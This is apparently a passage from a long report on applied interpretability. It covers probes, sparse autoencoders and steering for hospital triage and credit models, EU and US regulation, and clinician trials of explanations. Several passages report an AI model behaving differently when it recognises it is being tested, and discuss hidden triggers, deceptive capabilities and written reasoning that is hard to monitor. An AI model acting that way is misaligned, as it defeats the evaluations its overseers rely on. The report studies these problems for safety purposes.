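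Retraining the dictionary also means rechecking any alarm or audit report that refers to particular entries. SAEs can learn quite different features when only the random seed changes, so entry 5,000 in the new dictionary may not match entry 5,000 in the old one, or any other old entry. A probe is easier to maintain because the analysts can retrain it on the same labelled notes.

The hospital would therefore need to keep a fixed set of labelled notes and rerun the tests after every update. If the set included 200 notes that should trigger the alarm, a fall in detection from 95% to 85% would be obvious, but a fall of two points could be chance. If the hospital also relied on a causal claim, it would need to repeat the patching even if the detection rate was still good, because the new version might encode the patient's sex in the same place but use it differently. The hospital could do none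 of this if the supplier changed the model without telling its customers.

Simpler methods also need upkeep. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads this text may therefore catch less after a model update, even though the text is still in English and the monitor hasn't changed. A comparison of upkeep has to count this decline in the baseline too.

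### Scarce expertise and weak incentives

Orgad and colleagues list technical complexity as a main barrier to adoption. Most methods require users to understand a model's internals and know specialised software libraries, and people outside the field rarely bother when something simpler is available.

Few people have interpretability skills. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers applied lightweight interpretability tools to concrete safety problems, and that the equivalent of 100 to 200 worked on reverse engineering models. The two groups may overlap, and the review does not try to count everyone who could train a probe. Still, hospitals and banks would compete with AI companies for a small number of specialists.

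AI agents may relieve some of the shortage, since the agent in AuditBench already operated the tools by itself. An agent can also write the code for a patching experiment. But the hospital still needs someone who would notice if the experiment zeroed a constant that the whole network relies on, as happened in Yavuz's work on capital cities.

Research incentives do little to encourage tools that non-specialists can use. According to Orgad and colleagues, journals and conferences accept papers for a new method alone, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Researchers in other parts of machine learning have to beat established benchmarks, which gradually moved from toy problems to realistic ones. Interpretability has had few agreed benchmarks, so its researchers can more easily continue with small models and tasks that end after one predicted token, whereas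 a model used in a hospital may write a whole discharge summary.

Orgad and colleagues support this with figures from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. The share may be higher elsewhere, since authors who submitted to that workshop were presumably trying to be actionable, though the figure includes papers that only one reviewer flagged. They also cite a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, who found that other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas. In most citations, those researchers did not credit the papers with changing how anyone trained, designed or evaluated a model.

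They propose a checklist as a remedy. Researchers would name the problem and the audience, propose an action, carry it out themselves, and compare the result with standard baselines on realistic models. Carrying out the action is the hardest step. A researcher who finds a direction for the patient's sex would have to remove it and measure whether triage improved. That requires clinical data and a hospital willing to take part, and few interpretability researchers have either.

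### No agreed way to certify a finding

Suppose the hospital does hire a specialist, who reports that the patient's sex lowers the score for "urgent". The hospital's managers have no standard procedure for checking this. Lan and colleagues argue that the lack of one is keeping interpretability out of medicine, finance and other areas where mistakes are costly. They have good evidence that findings need auditing, since two conflicting accounts of the same small network passed peer review. They have less evidence that the lack of auditing is holding adoption back, because the other obstacles would remain even if every finding were audited.

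Peer reviewers can miss problems because important choices are easy to overlook in the method. One is the metric for a patching experiment, which Lan and colleagues warn can change the ranking of components. For example, an experiment might patch two attention heads, A and B, on two notes and score each result as "urgent" minus "routine". Patching A changes the score only on the first note, from −6 to −2. Patching B changes it only on the second, from 0 to 2. A ranks higher by average change in score, but B ranks higher by the number of notes whose score becomes positive.

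| | Average rise in score | Average rise in the probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 | 6 percentage points |
| Head B | 1 | 19 percentage points |

A matters twice as much as B when measured by score, but B matters about three times as much as A when measured by probability. This is because moving from "almost certainly not" to "probably not" changes a probability much less than moving from an even chance to "probably". Both calculations are correct. A hospital concerned with how many patients get the wrong answer has more reason to use probability, but a reader who saw only the final ranking would not know that there had been a choice of measure.

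Lan and colleagues recommend checks for common errors. Researchers should report results on random examples as well as favourable ones, confirm that the method fails on a random model, and follow a probe with an intervention. For patching, they should use several kinds of altered prompt and report how much the results vary. For an SAE feature, they should check how many true cases it misses.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform to develop such checks into standards. Researchers would use it to post replications, failed attempts and criticism of published work. Much of this material now gets lost in chat servers and social media threads. Experts would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. Another system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If someone found a fault in the way the hospital's specialist altered the notes, researchers could use this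 record to find every other claim that relied on the same technique.

Other fields offer precedents. Biologists have a minimum reporting standard for experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once, and doctors grade the certainty of medical evidence with a system called GRADE. Lan and colleagues want guidelines that are similarly minimal and open to revision, and they warn against treating a completed checklist as proof. They also say nobody should rely on their system until it has been tested.

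The proposal leaves open who would sign the certificate. A volunteer platform can collect criticism, but a hospital or its insurer may want a named body to take responsibility for the verdict. Volunteers also have little reason to examine one hospital's model, and couldn't if the weights and patient notes are confidential. The platform seems better suited to establishing which methods are trustworthy. A paid auditor could then apply those methods in private.

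### Two laboratories change course

The teams best placed to overcome these obstacles have recently changed what they work on. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from the goal of almost completely reverse-engineering networks. It now chooses problems it expects to matter for the safety of advanced AI and uses whatever method solves them.

The new approach relies mainly on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations. They came to think they had learned little from it, because nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be for any purpose. They learned more from tests on tasks such as detecting harmful requests. They now advise trying prompting, steering and probes before more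 complicated methods, and reviewing exploratory work after about two weeks.

Their leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Some of that rise could be a side effect of steering, but the intervention still showed that the original 0% was not a safe basis for a decision. The researchers needed only a direction to do this, not an explanation of the whole network. SAEs did no better than simple steering here.

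Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks through their components, but now gives more weight to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic science.

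The two teams reached similar conclusions for partly opposite reasons. Google DeepMind's researchers had seen simple methods work best, including just reading what Gemini wrote. Lindsey is concerned that reading what models write will work less well as they do more of their thinking internally, which makes tools for analyzing activations more urgent. Both can be right, since the Gemini case is from 2025 and Lindsey is describing the models of late 2026. For anyone choosing a tool, a comparison with a text-based baseline may therefore soon be out of date.

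Neither team has set out to help clinicians or loan applicants. A better monitor for concealed misbehaviour might eventually be adapted for a bank, but the laboratories will test it on their own models for their own purposes, so somebody else will have to show that it is useful there.

### The case for complete reverse engineering

Some researchers think the shift toward near-term applications is a mistake, partly because they believe major discoveries seldom come from people pursuing such goals. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical value of their theories before working them out. Model editing, which grew out of exploratory work, is a smaller example. But these are all successes chosen in hindsight, so they don't show how many undirected projects failed.

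Another objection is to the comparison with baselines. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that interpretability research has to do the extra work of examining a model's internals and then compete with methods that skip it, and that work survives if it scores well, whether or not it has increased anyone's understanding. This is a fair worry about how to run a research field, but it gives a hospital no reason to buy the tool that scores worse.

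The strongest reason to want a complete account of a network is that some decisions depend on knowing what it doesn't contain. Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone could credibly rule out deceptive capabilities or hidden triggers by testing a model from the outside. A test covers only the inputs somebody tried, and finding a circuit by patching doesn't rule out other routes to the same behavior. If researchers could account for everything a network does, they could rule out such a trigger.

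But in other areas, people accept weaker assurance than complete reverse engineering would give. Regulators approve drugs based on trials, sometimes before anyone knows how the drug works. Trials are convincing when the harm is common enough to appear in them. For example, if a triage model discounts women's symptoms, testing it on a few thousand matched notes would show this. Trials are much less convincing for a fault that somebody has hidden, such as a tendency to write insecure code only when the prompt gives a particular year. So complete reverse engineering would add much more where a model may have a hidden fault than where it makes ordinary mistakes.

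Nanda and colleagues argue that the next researcher to choose a project should usually choose a practical one, because curiosity already draws so many people to basic science. The 2025 staffing estimates are consistent with this, showing more people in reverse engineering than in applied work, but they predate Anthropic's change. Nanda and colleagues do not say that ambitious work should stop. They cannot rule out that it will succeed with more time, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. Nanda has been blunter in an interview. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary, he thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

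### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

Organisations in the EU will soon have a legal reason to explain some of their AI systems. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring, some public services and robot-assisted surgery as examples, and notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. Under the Act, providers develop a system or have it developed, and deployers use it. A hospital that buys a triage system is a deployer, while one that builds its own on an open model would probably be both a provider and a deployer.

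Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with clear instructions, which cover among other things:

- its purpose, accuracy and known risks
- where applicable, its technical capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output
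- the measures for human oversight, including any technical aids to interpreting the output
- the computing resources it needs, its expected lifetime, and how often it needs maintenance and software updates.

None of this requires anyone to read activations. A provider might comply with a scorecard and a good manual, or with feature attributions if they help deployers interpret the output. The phrase "where applicable" also leaves room for systems that explain little. But if a provider relies on a probe to help users interpret answers, the duty to describe maintenance would seem to include rechecking the probe after each update.

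Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools as one possible aid. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An alarm from a probe could help overseers watch for malfunctions, but it wouldn't be enough for deciding when to override an answer, because they have to judge whether that particular answer is wrong.

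Both articles are about the organisation and its staff. Article 86 gives some people affected by a decision a right to an explanation.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, explains that the new dates cover the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 13 and 14. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an official timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the dates:

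| High-risk systems | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, where product-safety laws already apply | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission may also limit particular duties for some Annex I products where the product-safety law already gives equal protection. This could matter for medical devices.

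The delay happened partly because technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers, which is far easier than arguing about what "sufficiently transparent" means. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

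The postponement did not settle what the duties mean in practice. Raposo (2026), a legal critic who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly provided more time. Supporters of the demands could make a similar complaint, because a later deadline does not make any explanation more accurate. A bank that wants a new credit model ready for December 2027 has to start designing it now, before any harmonised standard specifies how much explanation is enough.

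## Helping clinicians catch a model's errors

A nurse who oversees a triage model must decide for each patient whether to override it. If the model wrongly labels a woman with chest pain "routine", the nurse needs a sign of the error before the woman goes home. The model's overall accuracy can't provide that sign, because it is the same for every patient.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, gives researchers a way to measure whether clinicians rely on a model appropriately. Reliance is appropriate if the clinician follows the model when its estimate is better than their own and ignores it when it is worse. Following a worse estimate is over-reliance, and ignoring a better one is under-reliance. By this definition, an explanation that simply makes clinicians trust a model more may do harm.

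An explanation can help clinicians catch a model's errors only if it looks different when the model is wrong. Suppose a model misdiagnoses one X-ray in ten and shows a heat map of the areas that influenced each diagnosis. If the map looks sensible for 80% of the right diagnoses and 80% of the wrong ones, clinicians can't use its appearance to judge whether a diagnosis is right, even if it accurately shows what influenced the model. If it looks sensible for only 40% of the wrong ones, a diagnosis with an odd-looking map has a 25% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% overall.

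### The "false hope" argument

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to build trust among health workers, make a model's decisions transparent or reduce bias, though many people expect them to. The main difficulty is that a clinician often can't tell whether an explanation of one case makes sense, and falls back on intuition. For example, if a heat map highlights a kidney, the clinician may assume the model responded to the kidney, but it may have responded to something else in the same area.

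Heat maps may also highlight the wrong area. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a study that compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on chest X-rays for ten common conditions. The heat maps were consistently worse than the radiologists at locating the disease.

According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary of a talk by Ghassemi, explanations can still help people audit and monitor a system for flaws and biases. An auditor can compare thousands of heat maps and notice that many highlight the same hospital label, which a clinician looking at a single heat map could not do.

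In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that the argument applies mainly to images, because entries in a health record, unlike pixels, have meaning on their own. If an explanation highlights a patient's glucose and body mass index, a clinician may be able to judge whether those are sensible reasons for the model's output. Clinicians also regularly weigh conflicting evidence, such as a scan that suggests an infection and a blood test that doesn't, so they could treat an explanation as one more piece of evidence.

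The two sides also disagree about how much clinical trials can replace explanations. Critics compare AI tools to drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how the drugs work. Cinà and colleagues think complex AI tools are less like drugs than like X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because the machines can fail in ways the operator has to control. They also suggest using explanations to discard implausible models before an expensive trial begins.

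These replies show only that explanations could help with health records. A clinician may understand what "glucose" means and still not know whether the model gave it the right weight. Finding out whether clinicians catch more errors with explanations than without them requires experiments.

### Trials with clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues ran the most direct test, a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Each clinician saw written cases with chest X-rays, two without AI and then six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model in three of those six cases and from a deliberately biased one in the other three. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

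| What the clinicians saw | Change from their accuracy without AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good, and explanations did not significantly reduce that harm. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations clearly showed the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But clinicians did not make good use of these explanations, which did not suit them.

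The study does not rule out a moderate benefit. The confidence interval for the effect of adding explanations to the biased model's predictions runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, and the upper end would offset more than half of the harm the model caused. The clinicians also worked from written case descriptions, which they may treat with less care than real patients.

Nicolson and colleagues studied a different kind of explanation, which showed parts of training images that the model had matched to the image being assessed, as in the bird network from Rudin's group. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with the explanation as well.

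The model's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it further to 14.3 days, but with ten participants, that difference could easily be chance. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was also not a significant change. Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice might explain part of any improvement.

Most of the remaining errors came from clinicians trusting the model too little, and in the final stage under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it every time. The sonographers were also doing an unfamiliar task, since they normally measure a fetus instead of judging its age by eye. A study of a model that is better than its users provides little evidence about whether explanations help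 users catch its mistakes.

The averages also hide large differences between participants. Some did worse with explanations than without them, and neither age, experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but Nicolson and colleagues note that other studies found no link between how useful clinicians find explanations and how clinicians act. They also cite a study of antidepressant prescribing in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' decisions worse.

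A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found a low risk of bias in only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%). In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. Another surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heat maps as understandable and trustworthy, but it did not test their decisions.

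A positive result can show that explanations help clinicians catch errors only if the AI was sometimes wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its experiment included only correct advice. In such a test, clinicians would score perfectly if the explanations persuaded them to accept everything the AI said.

### Reading a triage model's activations

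Activations might offer a more direct warning than a heat map. If a model's activations represent a danger that its answer omits, a probe could detect the mismatch and alert the nurse. In March 2026, Basu and colleagues tested whether language models make this kind of error and whether changing the activations can correct it.

The study used 400 short cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of these contained a hazard, such as a severe allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. The other 200 were real, anonymised messages about patients on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 contained a hazard. Three physicians agreed on the correct label for each case.

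Two models then acted as triage assistants: Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model built around named concepts, and Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. A program counted a reply as a detection if it contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Steerling detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%), and Qwen detected 65 (45%).

A linear probe trained on Qwen's activations did much better, with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing gives 0.5. Basu and colleagues subtract the 45% from the 98% and describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

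That subtraction mixes two different measures, since one describes a ranking and the other the share of hazards detected. Other reported figures allow a fairer comparison. The probe made 15 errors in 400 cases, so it must have caught at least 129 of the 144 hazards, or about 90%. Qwen's detection rate was understated because the list of phrases missed advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". A better list raises the rate to 73%. The remaining gap is at least 17 points, but the probe had learned from hundreds of labelled cases, while Qwen had only its instructions.

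The mixture of cases is a more serious problem. Most hazards came from the physician and most harmless cases from real messages, and a probe could probably tell the two apart by their style. Suppose a classifier knows only where a case came from and ranks every written case above every real one. It compares a random hazard with a random harmless case as follows:

- The hazard is written and the harmless case is real in 132/144 × 188/256 = 67.3% of pairs, and the classifier ranks all of these correctly.
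- Both come from the same source in 30.5% of pairs, and it gets half of these right by guessing.
- The hazard is real and the harmless case is written in the remaining 2.2%, and it gets all of these wrong.

It needs no medical knowledge to reach an AUROC of 0.673 + 0.305/2 ≈ 0.83. The probe's 0.98 is clearly higher, so the probe also learned something else. But with 15 errors, it could have missed all 12 hazards in the real messages, which are most like a hospital's own work. Separate results for written and real cases would show whether it did, but Basu and colleagues do not give them.

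It is also unclear how much the probes reveal about the model's understanding. A probe scored 0.96 even at the earliest layer tested. The probes read an average over all the tokens in a case, and at such an early layer, that average may reflect little more than which words appear. A classifier that only counted words would have been a useful comparison, as it was in AxBench.

### Trying to correct the answers

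Basu and colleagues then tried to make the models detect hazards they had missed. For Steerling, they changed the values of 20 concepts related to the type of hazard. For Qwen, they raised 20 features of an SAE they had trained themselves. They also steered Qwen along the difference between its average activations for detected and missed hazards. They call this activation patching at layer 22 and truthfulness steering at layer 23, and count the two as separate methods. Because the operation is the same at both layers, their comparison covers three methods rather than four.

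| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set high | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | Not reported |
| Qwen, SAE features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | Not reported |
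| Qwen, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | Not reported |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not completed |

The Steerling rows cover only the written cases. Switching off hazard concepts corrected 17 misses, even though it should make a model less likely to mention a hazard. Switching off random concepts corrected even more. The sensible interpretation, which Basu and colleagues share, is that any disturbance changes some answers. The concepts' average values were also almost the same for detected and missed hazards, so they did little to distinguish the two.

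The February 2026 release of Steerling was a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so a prompt asking it to act as a triage assistant may have suited it badly. This was therefore not a fair test of what Steerling could do with further training.

The SAE result is even weaker evidence about SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on 62,662 tokens from the same 400 cases, about 8,000 times fewer than Korznikov and colleagues used. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 entries were active at once, which is not very sparse. No output changed under any condition, even with random features or at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers repaired the altered activations. But rebuilding an activation through an imperfect SAE normally disturbs the output at least a little, and a software fault would also explain why no output changed.

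Strong steering of Qwen produced the only positive result, but the researchers ran out of computing time before finishing the random control at strength 10. At strength 5, steering along a random direction at layer 23 corrected 3 misses but lost 9 detections, a net loss of 6, while the real direction had a net gain of 10. The effect therefore probably depends on the direction. Even at strength 10, Qwen still missed 76% of the hazards it had missed without steering.

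Two features of the design may make that result look better than it is. The researchers tested the direction on the same hazards they used to calculate it. They also counted only changes in how the model handled hazards, but steering that makes a model more alarmist would correct some misses while raising more false alarms among the 256 harmless cases. The experiment included the obvious baseline, an added instruction to watch for signs of urgency, but the comparison tables omit it.

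Better steering methods might, however, correct more errors. The study steered one layer at a time, whereas Heyman and Vandeputte got good results on other tasks by steering in every layer. Both triage models are also small and well behind the best models of late 2026, which may make different errors. The study is therefore only weak evidence that steering has fundamental limits, though it is good evidence that a high probe score does not guarantee an easy correction.

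### How often an alarm is right

Basu and colleagues suggest a simpler use for the probe, as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person instead of changing the model's answer. The monitor's value depends heavily on prevalence, the share of cases that really are hazards.

Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of hazards, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of harmless messages alone. In the real messages, 6% were hazards. Out of 1,000 such messages:

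| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Harmless | 94 | 846 | 940 |
| Total | 148 | 852 | 1,000 |

Only 54 of the 148 alarms, or about 36%, are correct. Among the physician's written cases, where 66% were hazards, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. A hospital that tested the monitor on written cases would therefore expect very few false alarms, but most of the alarms it received would be false.

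Counting the study's outputs by the original list of phrases, Steerling raised 66 alarms on the real messages. Four of them (6%) were right, which is no better than choosing messages at random. Qwen raised 21 alarms, of which 3 were right.

A monitor may still be useful when only 36% of its alarms are right. A nurse who reads the 148 flagged messages finds 54 of the 60 hazards, compared with about 9 if the nurse read 148 messages at random. If each check takes a minute, the review takes about two and a half hours and is worthwhile, but a hospital that sends an ambulance for every alarm needs far fewer false ones. If sensitivity stayed at 90%, raising specificity to 99% would make 85% of alarms right, but a stricter threshold usually lowers sensitivity.

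Catching the model's errors is harder than catching hazards, because the model has already found some of the hazards. Suppose the triage model flags 40 of the 60 hazards and correctly clears 840 of the 940 harmless messages. The monitor has to find the 20 missed hazards among the 860 messages that the model called routine. With the same 90% sensitivity and specificity, it raises 18 true alarms and 84 false ones, so about one alarm in six is correct. This assumes that the monitor does as well on the hazards the model missed as on the others. It may not, since a vaguely worded message is likely to be difficult for both.

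So the hospital should estimate an alarm's reliability from its own messages, using only those the model has marked "routine". Hazards are rare, so this takes a lot of labelled data. At the rate in this example, physicians would have to review about 4,300 "routine" messages to find 100 missed hazards.

### Sparse autoencoders on medical data

Medical researchers have also started to use SAEs on scans, documents and patient records. This work is further from clinical use than the trials of heat maps, and clinicians have done little of the testing.

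Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on the activations of two image models for about 910,000 CT and MRI images. They report that ten features recover up to 87.8% of the original performance at recognising anatomy, which was an AUROC of 0.907. The ten features therefore score about 0.80. Random guessing scores 0.5, which would count as recovering 55%.

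A language model described each feature from the images that activated it most, and a second copy had to pick the right description out of five. It chose correctly for 83 of the 100 most coherent features with one image model and 70 of 100 with the other. No clinician checked the descriptions, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation an important next step. Their scans also show only normal anatomy, so the features may identify a liver, but nobody has tested whether they help a radiologist notice that a model has overlooked a tumour in it.

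Clinicians took part in a study at Doctolib, which runs an online medical service. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) applied SAEs to a system that searches medical literature. Five medical experts read descriptions of features and judged whether each feature would respond to a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. The researchers had drawn the features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the experts would probably be less accurate on typical features.

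One of their examples comes close to what a clinician needs. A user asks which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The search ranks a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer 23rd. The features show why. The acne passage strongly activates "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance", but its "infant health" feature is at zero. A doctor who saw that zero might realise the passage concerns the wrong patients. However, the researchers already knew which passage was right, and the experts judged only what the features meant, not whether a search result was wrong.

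The largest project looks for new signs of disease instead of model errors. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to extract features from models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, with data from 41,628 patients. They tested 4,285 features against 141 later diagnoses and found 4,463 associations, involving 397 features, that passed a strict statistical threshold. Between 55% and 74% of the associations they retested held up in each of three other groups of patients.

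Many of these features are signs of general illness. A feature for fluid in the abdomen was associated with 68 later diagnoses, but only 14 remained after the researchers adjusted for other features and patient characteristics. Across all features, 27% of associations remained. In a separate test on 21 diagnoses, adding ten features to markers known from the literature raised the average AUROC from 0.749 to 0.774.

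This fits the view of Peng and colleagues that SAEs are best at finding concepts nobody has specified. Nearly half of the high-risk features from scans did not consistently appear in radiologists' reports. One of them, a pattern of severely swollen bowel, was associated with later sepsis. A system that pointed out such findings could help catch a radiologist's omission, but the main results include no trial of clinicians using it in patient care.

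### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has not settled what it wants from AI explanations. Its main document on the subject is a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The 67-page draft covers a device's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale, including its user interface, risks and data (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). Basu and colleagues read the draft to mean that the FDA expects clinicians to be able to recognise a model's errors.

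The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, when Chen (2026) reviewed it for manufacturers in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*. The FDA has placed the final version on the "B-list" of its planned publications, which has lower priority than the A-list. In October 2026, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even final FDA guidance is a recommendation, so a manufacturer may satisfy the agency in another way.

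The FDA is only beginning to consider the questions that language models raise. In August 2026, it published a nonbinding discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA's approach ranks devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. A model that sorts referral notes by itself would rank higher on independence than one that makes suggestions to a nurse. The Chamber supports the approach but wants it refined. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

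In the EU, the AI Act's rules on transparency and human oversight will not apply to high-risk medical devices until August 2028. Until then, manufacturers work mainly under the Medical Device Regulation. Cinà and colleagues point out that the regulation and related international standards already govern user training, which they consider the best remedy when clinicians misread explanations. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that such training would need to include practice with wrong predictions.

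Some critics think regulators should not require explanations of opaque models. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a 2021 article in *Science*, warns that such a requirement would in practice mean explanations added after the fact, because many FDA-authorised AI devices are black boxes. Basu and colleagues would instead require manufacturers to provide evidence that their tools help people detect and correct errors. For the hospital's triage model, that would mean giving nurses a realistic mix of right and wrong answers, with and without the tool, and counting how many wrong answers they catch and how many right ones they overturn.

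## Explaining credit decisions and validating bank models

When a bank uses a model to refuse a loan, the applicant needs the reasons for that refusal. The bank's validator, an expert who checks the model independently of the people who built it, needs evidence that the model is sound for everyone who might apply. One explanation rarely serves both, since a chart of error rates doesn't show an applicant that late payments led to the refusal, and one accurate refusal letter gives the validator almost no information about the other refusals.

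The two kinds of explanation also differ in how easily anyone can check them. A validator can later see which borrowers default, at least among those who got loans. The applicant cannot learn from later events whether the letter gave the right reasons, because those reasons describe the model, which the applicant cannot run.

### What US lenders must tell an applicant

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in its official commentary, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons but does not fix their number. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, points out that lenders can't just state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But they don't have to explain how or why a factor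 counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

US law therefore requires a lender to give only a short, accurate list of the factors behind a credit decision, which is less than the word "explanation" suggests. Feature attribution is popular with banks partly because it produces a ranked list of factors.

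The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to modern models. The first, from 2022, covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In the second, from 2023, the agency warned that overly broad or vague reasons break the law, in a passage that Compliance Alliance reproduces. The agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

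The withdrawal left the Act and Regulation B in force, so lenders must still give specific reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. Another rule changed Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes three major changes, none of which concerns notices.

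### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In a credit model, the team members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between an applicant's score and the average score. To calculate each input's share, SHAP reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the expected score, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

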